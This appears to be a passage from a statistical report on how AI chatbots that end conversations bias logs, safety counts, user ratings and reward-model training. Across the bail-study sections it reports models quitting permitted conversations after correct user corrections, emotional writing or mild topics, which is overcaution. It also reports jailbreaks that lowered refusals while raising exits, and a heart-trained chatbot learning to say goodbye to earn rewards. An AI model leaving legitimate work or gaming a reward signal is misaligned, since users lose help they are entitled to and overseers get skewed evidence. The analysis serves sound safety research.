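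The threshold for an exit seems to be high. For The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a reporter tried to make the model end a conversation, but it kept chatting. A single attempt is weak evidence of how often exits happen.

### The 2026 policy and Claude Code

Exits now also help enforce a rule. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a revised *Usage Policy*, effective November 12, 2026, that now prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The company told users that the ban applies only in extreme cases, where someone is repeatedly cruel to a model for no discernible purpose. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, it doesn't cover ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, or testing and research.

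Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) reports that ending the conversation remains the main way of enforcing the rule against cruelty to Claude. Anthropic has not set a precise threshold for when repeated behaviour counts as prohibited cruelty. Claude can now end conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer chat service, and in Claude Code, a programming tool. In 2025 it could do so only in the consumer chat interfaces.

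Exits are a poor count of violations of the new rule against cruelty toward the model, because the model may also exit after persistent requests for harmful content or because the user asked it to. Violations can also happen where the model can't exit. The policy applies to businesses that build their own products on Claude, but Anthropic describes the exit tool only for its own two products. Pooling all this traffic mixes conversations the model could end with ones it couldn't. Analysts also can't assume the second group is a valid control group, since a company's customers may behave quite differently from people on Claude.ai.

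People often get angry at a coding tool because its code doesn't work, so hostility in programming sessions is partly a sign of bad output. If the model ended such a session, the log would lack any later turns in which the user might have shown that the model's fix had also failed. The exemption for ordinary frustration should make this rare, but a team that measures how often coding sessions succeed would still want to separately check the sessions that the model ended.

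Anthropic could also suspend a user's account, which would keep all later conversations from that account out of the log, including the friendly ones. An exit removes far less data because the user can open a new chat. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, points out that the new rule doesn't explicitly mention bans. But the policy's general terms let Anthropic warn users or limit, suspend or terminate their access for any suspected violation.

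### What the June 2026 system card adds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports on the testing of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use, and Mythos 5 is for a small group of trusted partners. Another Claude model interviewed Mythos 5 about its situation, conducting around 40 interviews on each of 41 questions, including how much it values being able to end conversations. Mythos 5 expressed a wish to be able to end interactions with abusive users, and described this as a minimal form of control, not as relief from distress.

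In *Fable and Mythos*, the blogger thezvi notes that the model can already end conversations. Anthropic says that models lack much of the relevant knowledge about their own circumstances by default, which makes the mismatch less surprising. An interview answer is also weak evidence about which conversations the model would end. Anthropic found that under extended pressure, Mythos 5 could express opinions substantively different from those in the interviews, although it did so less than many other models. A long run of insults could have the same effect, since it is also extended pressure.

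When the tests made Mythos 5 choose between a change to its own circumstances and being more helpful to the user, it chose helpfulness somewhat more often than earlier models had. If the same tendency applies to exits, Mythos 5 will end fewer hostile conversations, and more of the difficult ones will stay in its log. It could get lower ratings than its predecessor on hostile conversations even if its replies were just as good. This is speculation, since the tests didn't measure exits.

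### How often exits happen

Anthropic has not published how often Claude ends conversations. It said in 2025 that the vast majority of users would not notice the feature, even when discussing highly controversial issues. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) found no figures to support that statement, either in 2025 or in the new policy, so outsiders can't check it.

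There also appears to be no study that directly measures how much exits bias training feedback, red-team results or estimates of abuse. Researchers have measured how often models leave when offered a way out of real conversations, but the bias also depends on what would have happened if the model had stayed. The size of the bias in any real log is therefore unknown. The claims below about its causes and direction are inferences, and the numbers in the worked examples are invented.

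### Turn limits, confrontation rules and timed blocks

Microsoft added a chatbot, Bing Chat, to its search engine in February 2023. After users published long conversations in which the chatbot became hostile or declared its love for them, Microsoft limited each chat to five turns. It raised the limit to six within days and later raised it further. A user who reached the limit had to start a new topic.

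Bing Chat also had safeguards that responded to what people wrote. Users extracted instructions from the chatbot that required it to stop replying and end the conversation when it was in a confrontation with the user. A separate classifier could also cut off a chat.

A fixed limit ends every conversation that reaches it, whatever the user has just said, like the planned end of a clinical trial. CATIE, the schizophrenia trial described earlier, planned to follow patients for no more than 18 months, so it could not provide results for month 19, but the limit itself did not distort the results for month 12. A confrontation rule ends only some conversations, and those that continue are calmer.

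Suppose 1,000 chats reach the end of turn five, and 50 of them are confrontations. Users would give the next reply a like in 80% of the calm chats and 20% of the confrontations, or 77% overall. If every chat is limited to five turns, the log has no replies at turn six, so nobody can calculate a like rate for that turn. If the chatbot instead ends only the 50 confrontations, the log has 950 replies at turn six and a like rate of 80%. The five-turn limit loses far more data, but ending only the confrontations is more likely to mislead because it leaves a like rate that looks usable.

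Fixed limits are also easier to learn from when they change. If Microsoft raised the limit from five turns to six and changed nothing else, the new logs would include turn six for everyone who wanted to continue, whether they were calm or hostile. Analysts could then estimate what the old logs were missing. They would have to assume that people don't behave differently when they know a limit is coming, but some surely do, for example by packing several questions into the last message.

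Auren, a companion chatbot, could block a user for a set time. A timed block removes both the continuation of the conversation and any new chats the user would have started during the block. This affects measures such as the number of abusive messages users send in the 24 hours after a chatbot ends a conversation. For Claude, that count would include messages sent in new chats, but for a chatbot that blocks users for 24 hours, it would be zero even if none of them had calmed down.

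### Why a full transcript could make exits missing at random

Like the confrontation rule, Claude's exits depend on what the user has written. Still, as the first section argued, the data lost to them are missing at random if the log keeps everything the model was shown. The developer can then in principle also calculate how likely each exit was. This is an inference from how language models work, and nobody seems to have tested it on real exits.

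To see how this would work, let h be everything the model has been shown up to and including the user's latest message. Let e(h) be the probability that the model exits at this point instead of replying, and let Y be the rating that the user would give to a reply. Y depends on h and on the reply, but also on things outside the text, such as whether the user has had a bad day. The exit depends only on h and on the random draw that a language model makes when it generates output. The draw has no connection to the user's day, so

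P(exit | h, Y) = e(h)

This is the definition of missing at random, with h as the recorded data.

As noted earlier, hidden reasoning can shape both the exit and the reply, so "the reply" needs a careful definition. The model might treat a message as a threat on one run and exit, but treat it as a bad joke on another and reply lightly. The log then contains only the light reply. The equation still holds if "the reply" means the one the model would give if someone reran it on the same text until it didn't exit. It may not hold for the reply of a model with no exit tool, which would also have to reply when it read the message as a threat. These are different estimands, and the second is closer to what a team wants to know when deciding whether to switch the tool off.

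If the model exits by writing a particular marker without reasoning first, a developer can read e(h) directly as the model's probability of writing that marker. If the model reasons first, the developer can estimate e(h) by running it on the same text many times and counting the exits. With 150 exits in 200 runs, the estimate is 75%, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

The probability that the model leaves a conversation open through turn t is then the product of its chances of not exiting at each turn:

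P(open through turn t) = (1 − e(h₁)) × (1 − e(h₂)) × … × (1 − e(hₜ))

Suppose the chance of an exit is zero for the first three turns, then 10%, 30% and 50% at turns four, five and six. The conversation gets past turn six with probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 31.5%. Inverse probability weighting would therefore count each conversation that got past turn six 1/0.315, or about 3.2, times.

Clinical trial statisticians estimate the chance that a patient drops out by looking at other patients with similar records, because they can't put the same patient back in month four 200 times and count how often the patient leaves. The estimate can be wrong if the records omit whatever led the patient to drop out.

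The developer would need everything the model was shown, including the visible chat, the developer's own instructions to the model, which users normally don't see, and any files or search results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* mentions an optional memory feature that can carry context from one of a user's chats to another. If that memory included insults from an earlier chat, the model could be much less likely to end the conversation in a rerun without the memory.

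The developer also has to rerun the right model. When Fable 5's safety classifiers detect certain topics, such as cybersecurity, Anthropic's apps pass the request to an older Opus model. One conversation can therefore contain replies from two models, which may not be equally likely to end it given the same text. Anthropic should still be able to rerun conversations with retired models, since Goa reports that it has committed to keeping their weights for as long as the company exists. Outside researchers usually don't have the weights or the logs.

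### Where the argument breaks down

Analysts often don't work with full transcripts, even inside the company that has them. For privacy reasons, they may see only summaries or software-assigned labels. Anthropic, for example, describes its study of around 400,000 Claude Code sessions as a privacy-preserving analysis. Labels can leave out what led the chatbot to end a conversation.

Suppose software labels 200 conversations "abusive". In 100 of them, the user is frustrated and swears at the model. The model ends 10% of these. If it always replied instead, users would like its next reply 60% of the time. In the other 100, the user is cruel for no apparent reason. The model ends 90% of these, and users would like its next reply 10% of the time.

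| Invented example | Frustrated users | Cruel users | All "abusive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Exits | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Next replies in the log | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Likes in the log | 54 | 1 | 55 |
| Like rate in the log | 60% | 10% | 55% |
| Like rate if the model always replied | 60% | 10% | 35% |

An analyst who sees only the label finds that the model ended half of the abusive conversations. Weighting by the label counts each remaining conversation twice, so the like rate stays at 55%. An analyst with the transcripts and the exit probabilities would get the correct 35%. The data lost to the same 100 exits are missing at random given the transcripts and exit probabilities, but missing not at random given only the label.

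Full transcripts don't solve the overlap problem described earlier, in which the model nearly always exits in the worst cases, but reruns do reveal it. If the model exits in all 1,000 reruns of a conversation, the chance that it would reply is probably below 0.3%, by a standard rule for events that never occur in a sample. Any such conversation that did continue would have to represent more than 300 others, making an average that depends on it unreliable.

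Even a moderate exit rate leaves few long conversations. If the model has a 50% chance of ending the conversation at each hostile turn, only about 3% of conversations are still open after five. An analyst might have plenty of data on how the model responds to the first hostile message after its refusals but almost none on the fifth, even though testers need the later turns most to learn whether the model eventually gives in.

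The calculation also covers only the model's part in what goes missing. A rating enters the log only if the model replies and the user then chooses to rate the reply:

P(rating in log | h, Y) = (1 − e(h)) × P(user rates | h, Y)

The developer can calculate the first factor, but the second depends on the user, and the developer can't learn it by rerunning the model. Even a perfect correction for exits would not remove the ordinary bias of voluntary ratings.

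After a chatbot ends a conversation, one user might open a new chat and apologise, another might open one and continue the insults, and a third might never return. Their reasons may not appear in the transcript, so researchers can't assume that the users who return are representative of those who don't.

Ratings of the exits themselves have a similar problem. Anthropic encourages users to send feedback when an exit surprises them, which is a sensible way to find mistakes. But users who expected the exit have less reason to respond, so the feedback will probably make exits look less justified than they are overall.

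Users' privacy choices can also affect which conversations are available for training. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic may use consumer conversations to improve future models under certain conditions, including when the user has given permission or after a safety review. Ended conversations seem more likely than most to get a safety review. Many of the hostile conversations available for training could therefore come from reviews, while the ordinary ones come mostly from users who agreed to share their data. Exit probabilities can't correct for that difference.

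### Whether exits are too rare to matter

Anthropic says that its chatbot ends conversations only in extreme edge cases. If so, one could argue that any resulting bias would affect too few conversations to justify much effort.

As the first section showed, that is correct for overall averages but not for safety statistics, which count events that can be as rare as exits. Suppose the model ends 100 out of a million conversations, and would have given a harmful reply in five of those 100 if it had continued. Suppose also that the other 999,900 conversations contain five harmful replies in total. The log then contains five harmful replies instead of the ten there would have been without exits, so it understates the number by half, even though it is 99.99% complete.

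Five is still the correct count of conversations that led to a harmful reply, but it understates how readily the model produces such replies under pressure. The developer would need to know that if it planned to offer the same model to businesses without an exit tool.

Exits could also make a model look worse than it is. Claude is supposed to exit only after it has refused or redirected the user several times. A model that has started to comply has less reason to exit, so those conversations may be more likely to stay open. In the example of 100 hostile conversations, suppose the model was refusing firmly in the 60 it ended, and would have given a harmful reply in only 1% of them. In the other 40, it was wavering, and the rate is 10%. The logged rate for hostile conversations with a next reply would then be 10%, but the rate without exits would have been (60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.1) / 100, or 4.6%.

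In that case, the count of harmful replies is slightly too low, at 4 instead of 4.6, but the rate is more than double the true rate. A developer that saw only the rate might work hard to make the model refuse more firmly, even though it already refused firmly in most of the conversations missing from the log.

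## The 2025 study that offered models a way out of real conversations

No developer has published exit rates from a live chatbot, so the best evidence on which conversations models leave comes from an experiment. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) gave language models real conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots, along with a way to leave, and recorded when the models used it. The paper calls leaving "bail". Fish works at Anthropic, and Ensign did the research in Anthropic's fellowship programme.

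The conversations came from two collections. WildChat has a million conversations from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in exchange for their data. ShareGPT has about 95,000 from a website where people posted their ChatGPT logs. The researchers kept only the English part of WildChat and, to save money, used a quarter of it.

For every user message, the researchers gave the model under test the conversation up to that point, had it write its own reply, and checked whether it also exited. They then moved on to the next user message, keeping the original chatbot's reply in the transcript instead of the new one. They recorded exits but never ended a conversation because of one, and they told the models this in the offers. They reported the share of conversations with at least one exit.

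The study ran this test on three models, Gemma-2-2b, Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-32B. All three are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and small by current standards, with roughly 2, 7 and 32 billion parameters. In a blog post about the work, *The LLM has left the chat*, Ensign explains that running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on their own old conversations would have cost too much.

### Three ways to offer an exit

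The first way was a tool that the model could call, as it might call a web search. For the second, the researchers instructed the model to write the string SWITCHCONVERSATION if it preferred to leave. For the third, they inserted a temporary message after the model's reply. They presented it as a well-being check and asked the model to answer with one of two emoji, one for staying and one for leaving. They then deleted the question and the answer.

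The researchers worded all three offers as a switch to a new interaction because they worried that the phrase "end the conversation" might discourage models from accepting. When they tried that phrase, exit rates rose for some models and methods.

The study let models leave simply because they preferred to, a much looser standard than the rules for when Claude can end a conversation. Its results are therefore closer to how often a model would leave if nobody discouraged it.

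Models also responded differently to being told that leaving would change nothing. Qwen2.5-7B sometimes called the tool 5 to 15 times in a row before answering the user. The newer Qwen3-8B, which Ensign and colleagues tested on other prompts, often wrote in its reasoning that the call was only a check and would not affect the conversation. It may be that Qwen2.5-7B treated the offer as a real exit and Qwen3-8B treated it as a question about whether it would leave.

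### How often the models left

The models exited in 0.28% to 32% of conversations, depending on the model, the method and the collection. Ensign and colleagues give two reasons why these figures are probably too high.

The transcripts contained another model's replies, which may have affected how often the tested models left. To check, the researchers added replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 to a set of written test prompts, then inserted the question about leaving. Exit rates were up to four times as high as when the models saw their own replies. GPT-4's replies may partly explain this, because most were the same one-line refusal, after which other models often exited. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were varied and had a similar effect, which the researchers could not explain.

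The other reason applies only to the inserted question. Of 8,319 cases in which Qwen2.5-7B favoured leaving a WildChat conversation, 1,852 (22%) were mistakes. The model might try to translate the question about leaving if the user had been asking for translations, or mistake it for the missing document if the user had asked for a summary but forgotten to attach the text. Asking the model to confirm its choice caught only 3 of these mistakes, or 166 if it reasoned first.

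After allowing for both problems, the researchers put the real-world rate at 0.06% to 7%. Dividing both ends of the original range by 4 and then by 1.22 gives these figures. Removing 22% of exits would instead mean multiplying by 0.78, which gives about 6.2% at the top, a small difference. A bigger problem is that the adjustment divides by four for every model and method, although four was the largest overestimate they found, on single test prompts with the inserted question. For a model with a smaller overestimate, the true rate could be well above the adjusted one.

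The fourfold effect shows that an exit can depend heavily on the chatbot's earlier replies, so an analyst who corrects a log by classifying conversations only by what the user wrote would miss a major influence. Conversations that switch models partway through, as some of Anthropic's do, could have unusual exit rates for the same reason.

None of these percentages gives the share of messages that would be lost, which also depends on how early the model leaves a conversation.

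### Which conversations the models left

Ensign and colleagues sorted the 8,319 cases in which Qwen2.5-7B left a conversation, using clustering software and the reasons the model gave. Many of the categories were predictable, such as harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), insults, and repeated requests after a refusal. Sexual and other "not safe for work" material accounted for 3,614 conversations.

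Another 728 were about fish dying from farts, probably all from one user.

If that count comes from the same 8,319 cases, one person produced almost 9% of them. The study's confidence intervals treat conversations as independent, so they are probably too narrow. The problem would be worse for a small service with a few persistent users, because its exit rate could change a lot when one of them left.

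Some categories were unexpected. Qwen2.5-7B sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out an error. When asked why, it answered that leaving would stop the user from relying on more wrong information. Models also left over gross subjects, such as a six-month-old tuna sandwich, and over emotional intensity, even when it was as mild as a user struggling with writer's block. According to Ensign's post, small models sometimes confused themselves with the user and treated the user's struggles as their own, but some larger models also left emotional conversations.

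The table matches some of these categories with the records that would become scarcer if models could actually end conversations. The right-hand column is inference, since the experiment removed no records.

| What the user does | What the log would lose |
|---|---|
| Points out an error, correctly or not | How the model recovers from mistakes |
| Brings up a gross subject | Ordinary health questions, some comedy and fiction |
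| Writes with strong emotion | Emotional support, help with personal writing |
| Asks for role-play | Creative writing, including harmless requests |
| Repeats a request after a refusal | Whether the model eventually gives in |
| Insults the model | Later abuse in the same conversation |
| Asks for something the model can't do, such as an image | How users react to the model's limits |
| Asks about the model's feelings or shutdown | How people relate to chatbots |

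The row on errors shows how selective the loss can be. The user corrects the model before the exit, so the correction stays in the log, and a count of corrected errors up to that point would be unaffected. But the log would lack the model's second attempt and the user's verdict on it, leaving a developer short of examples for training a model to take correction well.

Ensign and colleagues call several of these exits undesirable. Leaving a conversation about normal bodily functions, for example, could make a user feel needlessly ashamed. If a developer discourages such exits with stricter rules, as Anthropic does, the missing conversations will be of different kinds from those in this study.

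The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) gives a rough idea of which subjects might be affected in newer models. It scores interactions by how good or bad they appear to be for a model, judging from its behaviour, and reports that the scores correlate with use of a stop button. Attempted jailbreaks scored lowest, at −1.63. Users in crisis scored −1.34 and violent threats −1.33, while coding scored +0.70. If exits simply followed these scores, logs would be missing material from people in crisis about as often as from people making threats. Claude's rules depart from this pattern by making an exception for users at risk.

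### The BailBench prompts

The real conversations were too repetitive and had too much sexual material for comparing many models, so the researchers built their own test set, BailBench. It has 1,630 prompts, 10 for each of 163 categories. A language model drafted the prompts and the researchers edited them. They ran each prompt 10 times per model and method.

The median exit rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open-weight models. These rates don't show how often models would exit real conversations, because 1,460 of BailBench's prompts (90%) are about harm. Ensign and colleagues describe BailBench as a diagnostic tool and concede that some prompts are "comically evil".

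Every BailBench prompt is also a single message, so the benchmark has no abusive users, persistent requests, role-play or jailbreaks, although a separate experiment added jailbreaks. This is a serious gap for safety logs, because a model following a rule like Claude's ends conversations mainly after a user has persisted. The researchers list how models behave with abusive users as an open question.

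### Exits without refusals

The study suggests that refusals, which developers already track, would not reliably predict where exits would leave data missing. Models exited without refusing in 0% to 13% of the real conversations, depending on the model and method. Across the models tested on BailBench, refusal rates had no clear relation to exit rates, though the statistical tests were inconclusive.

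Some of the figures for exits without refusals are approximations. When a model calls the tool or writes the string, it may write nothing else, so there is no reply to classify as a refusal. For these two methods, the researchers multiplied a prompt's exit rate by the share of replies that weren't refusals when the model had no way to exit. If a model refuses a prompt half the time and exits 20% of the time, the approximation gives 10%, but the true figure could be anything from 0%, if it exits only when it would have refused, to 20%.

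Refusals and exits diverged more when jailbreaks were used. The researchers started each conversation with a jailbreak and a compliant answer, then ran the BailBench prompts on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Refusals tended to fall, as intended, while exits tended to rise. Exits without refusals reached 34% in some combinations, compared with 0% to 2% without a jailbreak.

In these two models, the jailbreaks that made compliance more likely also made exits more likely, which bears on the previous section's argument that a model has less reason to exit once it has started to comply. If the same happened in a live system, exits would cut off some of the conversations in which the model was most likely to produce harmful output, and the model would look safer in the log than it was.

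The evidence from other models is mixed. *What drives LLM bail*, a small follow-up study, ran BailBench prompts thousands of times on Kimi K2-Thinking, a reasoning model, and found few cases in which the model complied and then left. That test used no jailbreaks, which may explain the difference. The same study found an internal feature in Gemma-3-12B that could raise or lower exits while barely affecting refusals, which supports the view that exiting and refusing are separate behaviours.

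### Why a correction for one system won't fit another

The study did not produce a standard correction, such as counting each remaining hostile conversation 1.1 times, because exit rates varied with the model, the subject and the form of the offer, and these influences don't combine in a simple way. Ensign and colleagues found that rewording an offer mostly changed how often a model left, with little change in which subjects led it to leave. Switching methods, for example from the tool to the inserted question, changed which prompts it left. An analyst could perhaps adjust for new wording by rescaling the exit rates, but would need to measure them again for a new method.

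The order of the two options can affect how often a model leaves. On 59 neutral prompts, one small model, Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B, left 59% of the time when the inserted question listed leaving first and 11% when it listed staying first. This model was an outlier that left almost every conversation, and a slightly larger one with identical post-training data didn't behave that way. In the Gemma follow-up, requiring the model to explain its choice more than doubled its exit rate, and forbidding an explanation halved it.

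This sensitivity could be useful. Randomizing the order of the options might provide the exclusion restriction that Heckman's correction needs, because the researchers delete the question before the conversation continues.

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, found a similar dependence on format for AI preferences in general. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including the freedom to leave a distressing interaction, in five question formats. Of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's, 87.6% depended on the format and 12.4% held across formats. That result covers five of the models, because the other three, including Claude, gave too few usable answers. Hung says the missing answers are not missing at random, but their concentration in three models shows only that they aren't missing completely at random, since the analyst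 knows which model gave each answer.

Newer tests with scripted users fill some of the gap on abuse. Mehta (2026, *AI Can Hang Up Now, It Still Takes the Abuse*) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an exit tool worded much like Anthropic's policy. The model left 8 of 16 conversations with persistent harmful requests but none of 16 with verbal abuse. With so few conversations, the true rate for verbal abuse could still be well above zero, but the difference is large enough to show that a single correction won't suit all hostile conversations.

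*How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models from July 2026 on harmless tasks such as coding and planning. Each model went through 48 conversations, in English or Chinese, in which a scripted user became more abusive over five turns. The models had no exit tool, so the researchers counted replies in which the model said it would not continue and offered no way to resume.

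At the fifth turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it was leaving in 24 of 48 conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol in 15, Qwen3 Max in 13 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 10. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 never did. A model that writes "I will leave the conversation here" might not call a tool that would end it.

Still, if each statement had been a real exit, 62 of the 384 conversations across all eight models would have ended at that point. An analyst correcting with the average exit rate would then count each remaining conversation about 1.19 times. Gemini's 24 remaining conversations would count as about 29, although the true number was 48. Claude Fable 5's 48 would count as about 57, although it had lost none.

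A model can also stop helping without leaving. In all 48 of its final replies, Claude Fable 5 said it remained available, but only 7 contained any work on the task. The log of such a conversation would be complete but would contain little evidence of how well the model codes or plans for an abusive user.

The script continued regardless of what the model wrote, so Guey and colleagues could also see how the model replied after saying it was leaving. In four conversations, the model said this at the fourth turn. In three of them, its next reply, to a user who was still abusive, did not say it was leaving. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, but if the model had been able to exit, none of the four next replies would have been in the log.

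## User ratings and preference pairs used in training

Developers can train a chatbot on its users' reactions. Which replies get a reaction depends on which users choose to react and, if the chatbot can end a conversation, on whether the conversation lasts long enough for them to react. A Meta study describes one such training system in detail and shows how the timing of users' reactions can change what a chatbot learns, though the study isn't about chatbots ending conversations.

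### Meta's training on Love reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of replies get one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these hearts to train new versions of the chatbot. The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs up partly because hearts correlated more strongly with whether a new user was still active in the second week.

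Researchers at Meta labelled each reply 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't. They then built a set of a million examples, oversampling the hearts so that they made up 10%. Each example contains up to ten turns of history, the user's latest message, the reply and the label. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested those versions on real users.

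Meta then trained a 70-billion-parameter chatbot against three reward models at once. One predicted hearts. The other two scored helpfulness and safety, and were trained on comparisons by expert annotators. The chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, and the training used the one that scored best. The researchers made three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

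| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In absolute terms, hearts rose from about 1,000 per million replies to about 1,280 in the aggressive version.

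The last row of the table reflects a flaw in using hearts as a training signal. Users often leave a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, so in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye as a result. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the aggressive version sometimes answered a confused user with repeated farewells. Those users could keep writing, but if a model trained this way also had an exit tool, it might end conversations with people who had done nothing wrong. The missing data would then come from friendly conversations as well as hostile ones.

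Han and colleagues also found that the heart predictor was biased against safety. It sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals, because users rarely react warmly to being refused. They tried using a safety classifier to filter these examples out of the training data, but this barely helped, so they left the data unchanged and relied on the separate safety model to counteract the bias.

Exits would not remove this bias. Because they tend to follow refusals, they would keep some later refusals, and their labels of 0, out of the log. But the share of refusals that earn a heart would stay close to zero no matter how many were missing.

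Han and colleagues mention that a developer might instead use whether the user continues the conversation. That signal could be worse, because the user can't continue after the model ends the conversation. Unless the system records these exits separately, it would count the closing message as one that made the user leave.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

Meta's helpfulness and safety models learned from raters' choices between pairs of replies. The standard way to turn these choices into scores is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) writes in essentially this form:

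P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the conversation so far, r is the score the reward model gives a reply, and σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen by the rater. If one reply scores 1 point higher, its chance rises to about 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, to about 88%.

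Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

−Σ log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

over all the pairs. Suppose the same two kinds of reply compete many times, and raters choose A in a share p of the cases. The best-fitting lead for A is then log(p / (1 − p)). This is positive if p is above one half and negative if it is below, so a small change in p near one half can reverse which kind of reply the chatbot learns to write.

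The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score changes none of its predictions, so the data can't show whether a reply should score 1 or 6. This usually doesn't matter, but it becomes a problem when a developer has to decide what score to give an exit.

Single ratings, such as hearts, are easier to collect than pairs. To compare the two, Han and colleagues took a public set of pairs, randomly discarded one reply from each and trained on the rest as likes and dislikes. Accuracy at picking the better reply fell by only 3%. In real logs, however, the chatbot doesn't choose its replies at random, so the drop could be different.

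In an invented example with 100 mildly hostile and 100 severely hostile conversations, users like 70% of replies in the mild ones and 20% in the severe ones, whatever the chatbot writes. The chatbot is firm in all the severe conversations and half the mild ones, and placates the user in the rest. Firm replies therefore get likes 37% of the time and placating ones 70%, although neither is better. If the model ends 20% of the mild conversations and 80% of the severe ones, the like rate for firm replies rises to 53%, so in this case the exits make the data less misleading. A reward model given the conversation history could correct for some of the difference, but preference pairs avoid it altogether because both replies answer the same message.

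### What an exit takes out of the training data

A *context* is all the text that comes before the reply a reward model scores. When a model ends a conversation, the contexts of later turns are never created, including any that would have contained a user's fifth demand for the same thing. The message that triggered the exit stays in the log, but a system like Meta's, which builds each example from a context, a reply and a label, has only a closing message to use as the reply.

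An exit can also remove ratings of later replies in common contexts. The user in the first section's example might have apologised at turn seven and gone back to the job application. The log probably has plenty of conversations about job applications, so losing this one has little effect on what the reward model learns about that subject. But the log also loses evidence of what people think of a chatbot's replies after an argument. Meta's users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. If this user would have done the same, the exit came before the point when a reaction was most likely.

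Users can also rate the exit itself, and as noted earlier, those who choose to do so probably make exits look less justified than they are. In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 users would approve of the exit if asked, and 600 would disapprove. If 4% of those who approve and 20% of those who disapprove leave a rating, the log has 16 thumbs up and 120 thumbs down, which puts approval at about 12% instead of the true 40%.

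Even a complete set of these ratings would be a poor guide for training, because someone who has just sent a long run of insults will probably dislike being cut off, whether or not the ending was justified. A model trained to please that person would learn to stay in conversations it is supposed to leave.

For Claude, the permission and safety-review conditions described earlier also affect which chats are available for training, before exits remove anything.

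### How a learned preference can reverse

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its chatbot should answer hostile users firmly or placate them. The developer takes 200 hostile contexts from its logs but keeps only those in which the chatbot replied. For each, a rater compares a firm reply with a placating one.

| Invented example | Mild | Severe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile contexts | 100 | 100 | 200 |
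| Chance of an exit | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Contexts kept | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Firm reply preferred, all contexts | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Firm reply preferred, contexts kept | 32 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 48 of 100 |
| Weight | 1.25 | 5 | |
| Firm reply preferred, after weighting | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 120 of 200 |

If raters had judged all 200 contexts, the firm reply would have won 60% of the comparisons, putting its Bradley–Terry score 0.41 above the other reply's. In the data the developer kept, it wins 48%, and its score is 0.08 below. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to placate users, even though no rater made a mistake.

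Inverse probability weighting, described earlier, restores the 60% by counting each remaining mild comparison 1.25 times and each severe one 5 times. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the 100 weighted comparisons carry about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones. Changing one judgment in a severe context moves the result by 2.5 points.

A good objection to this example is that a reward model takes the conversation as input, so it can learn that firm replies are worse in mild contexts and better in severe ones. Their leads would be −0.41 in mild contexts and +1.39 in severe ones, and exits would bias neither. The developer would lose only precision, since the standard error of the preference in severe contexts would be about 9 percentage points with 20 comparisons and 4 with 100.

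The objection holds if the reward model can tell the two kinds of context apart and has enough examples of both. With only a few severe examples, it may apply what it learned from the mild ones. It may also lack the text that made a conversation severe. Meta's heart predictor, for instance, received at most ten turns of history, so it couldn't account for earlier threats. Reversals are therefore most likely where severe contexts are rare or the model receives little of the history.

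### When the model always exits

The bias grows as exits from severe contexts become more certain. The following table keeps everything else in the invented example the same.

| Chance of a severe exit | Severe contexts kept | Firm reply preferred, contexts kept | Weight per severe context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80 | 60% | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 48% | 5 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 42% | 20 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 40% | 100 |
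| 1 | 0 | 40% | none exists |

The preference reverses once the chance of a severe exit passes about 73%. At 99%, weighting still works on average, but half of the estimate comes from one comparison.

If endings remove 100% of the severe comparisons, the data contains no information about severe contexts. Firm replies might have won all of those comparisons or none, so their overall share of wins could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, and the developer can't tell which kind of reply is better. The reward model would still score replies in severe contexts, but it would base those scores on mild contexts, where raters preferred placating replies.

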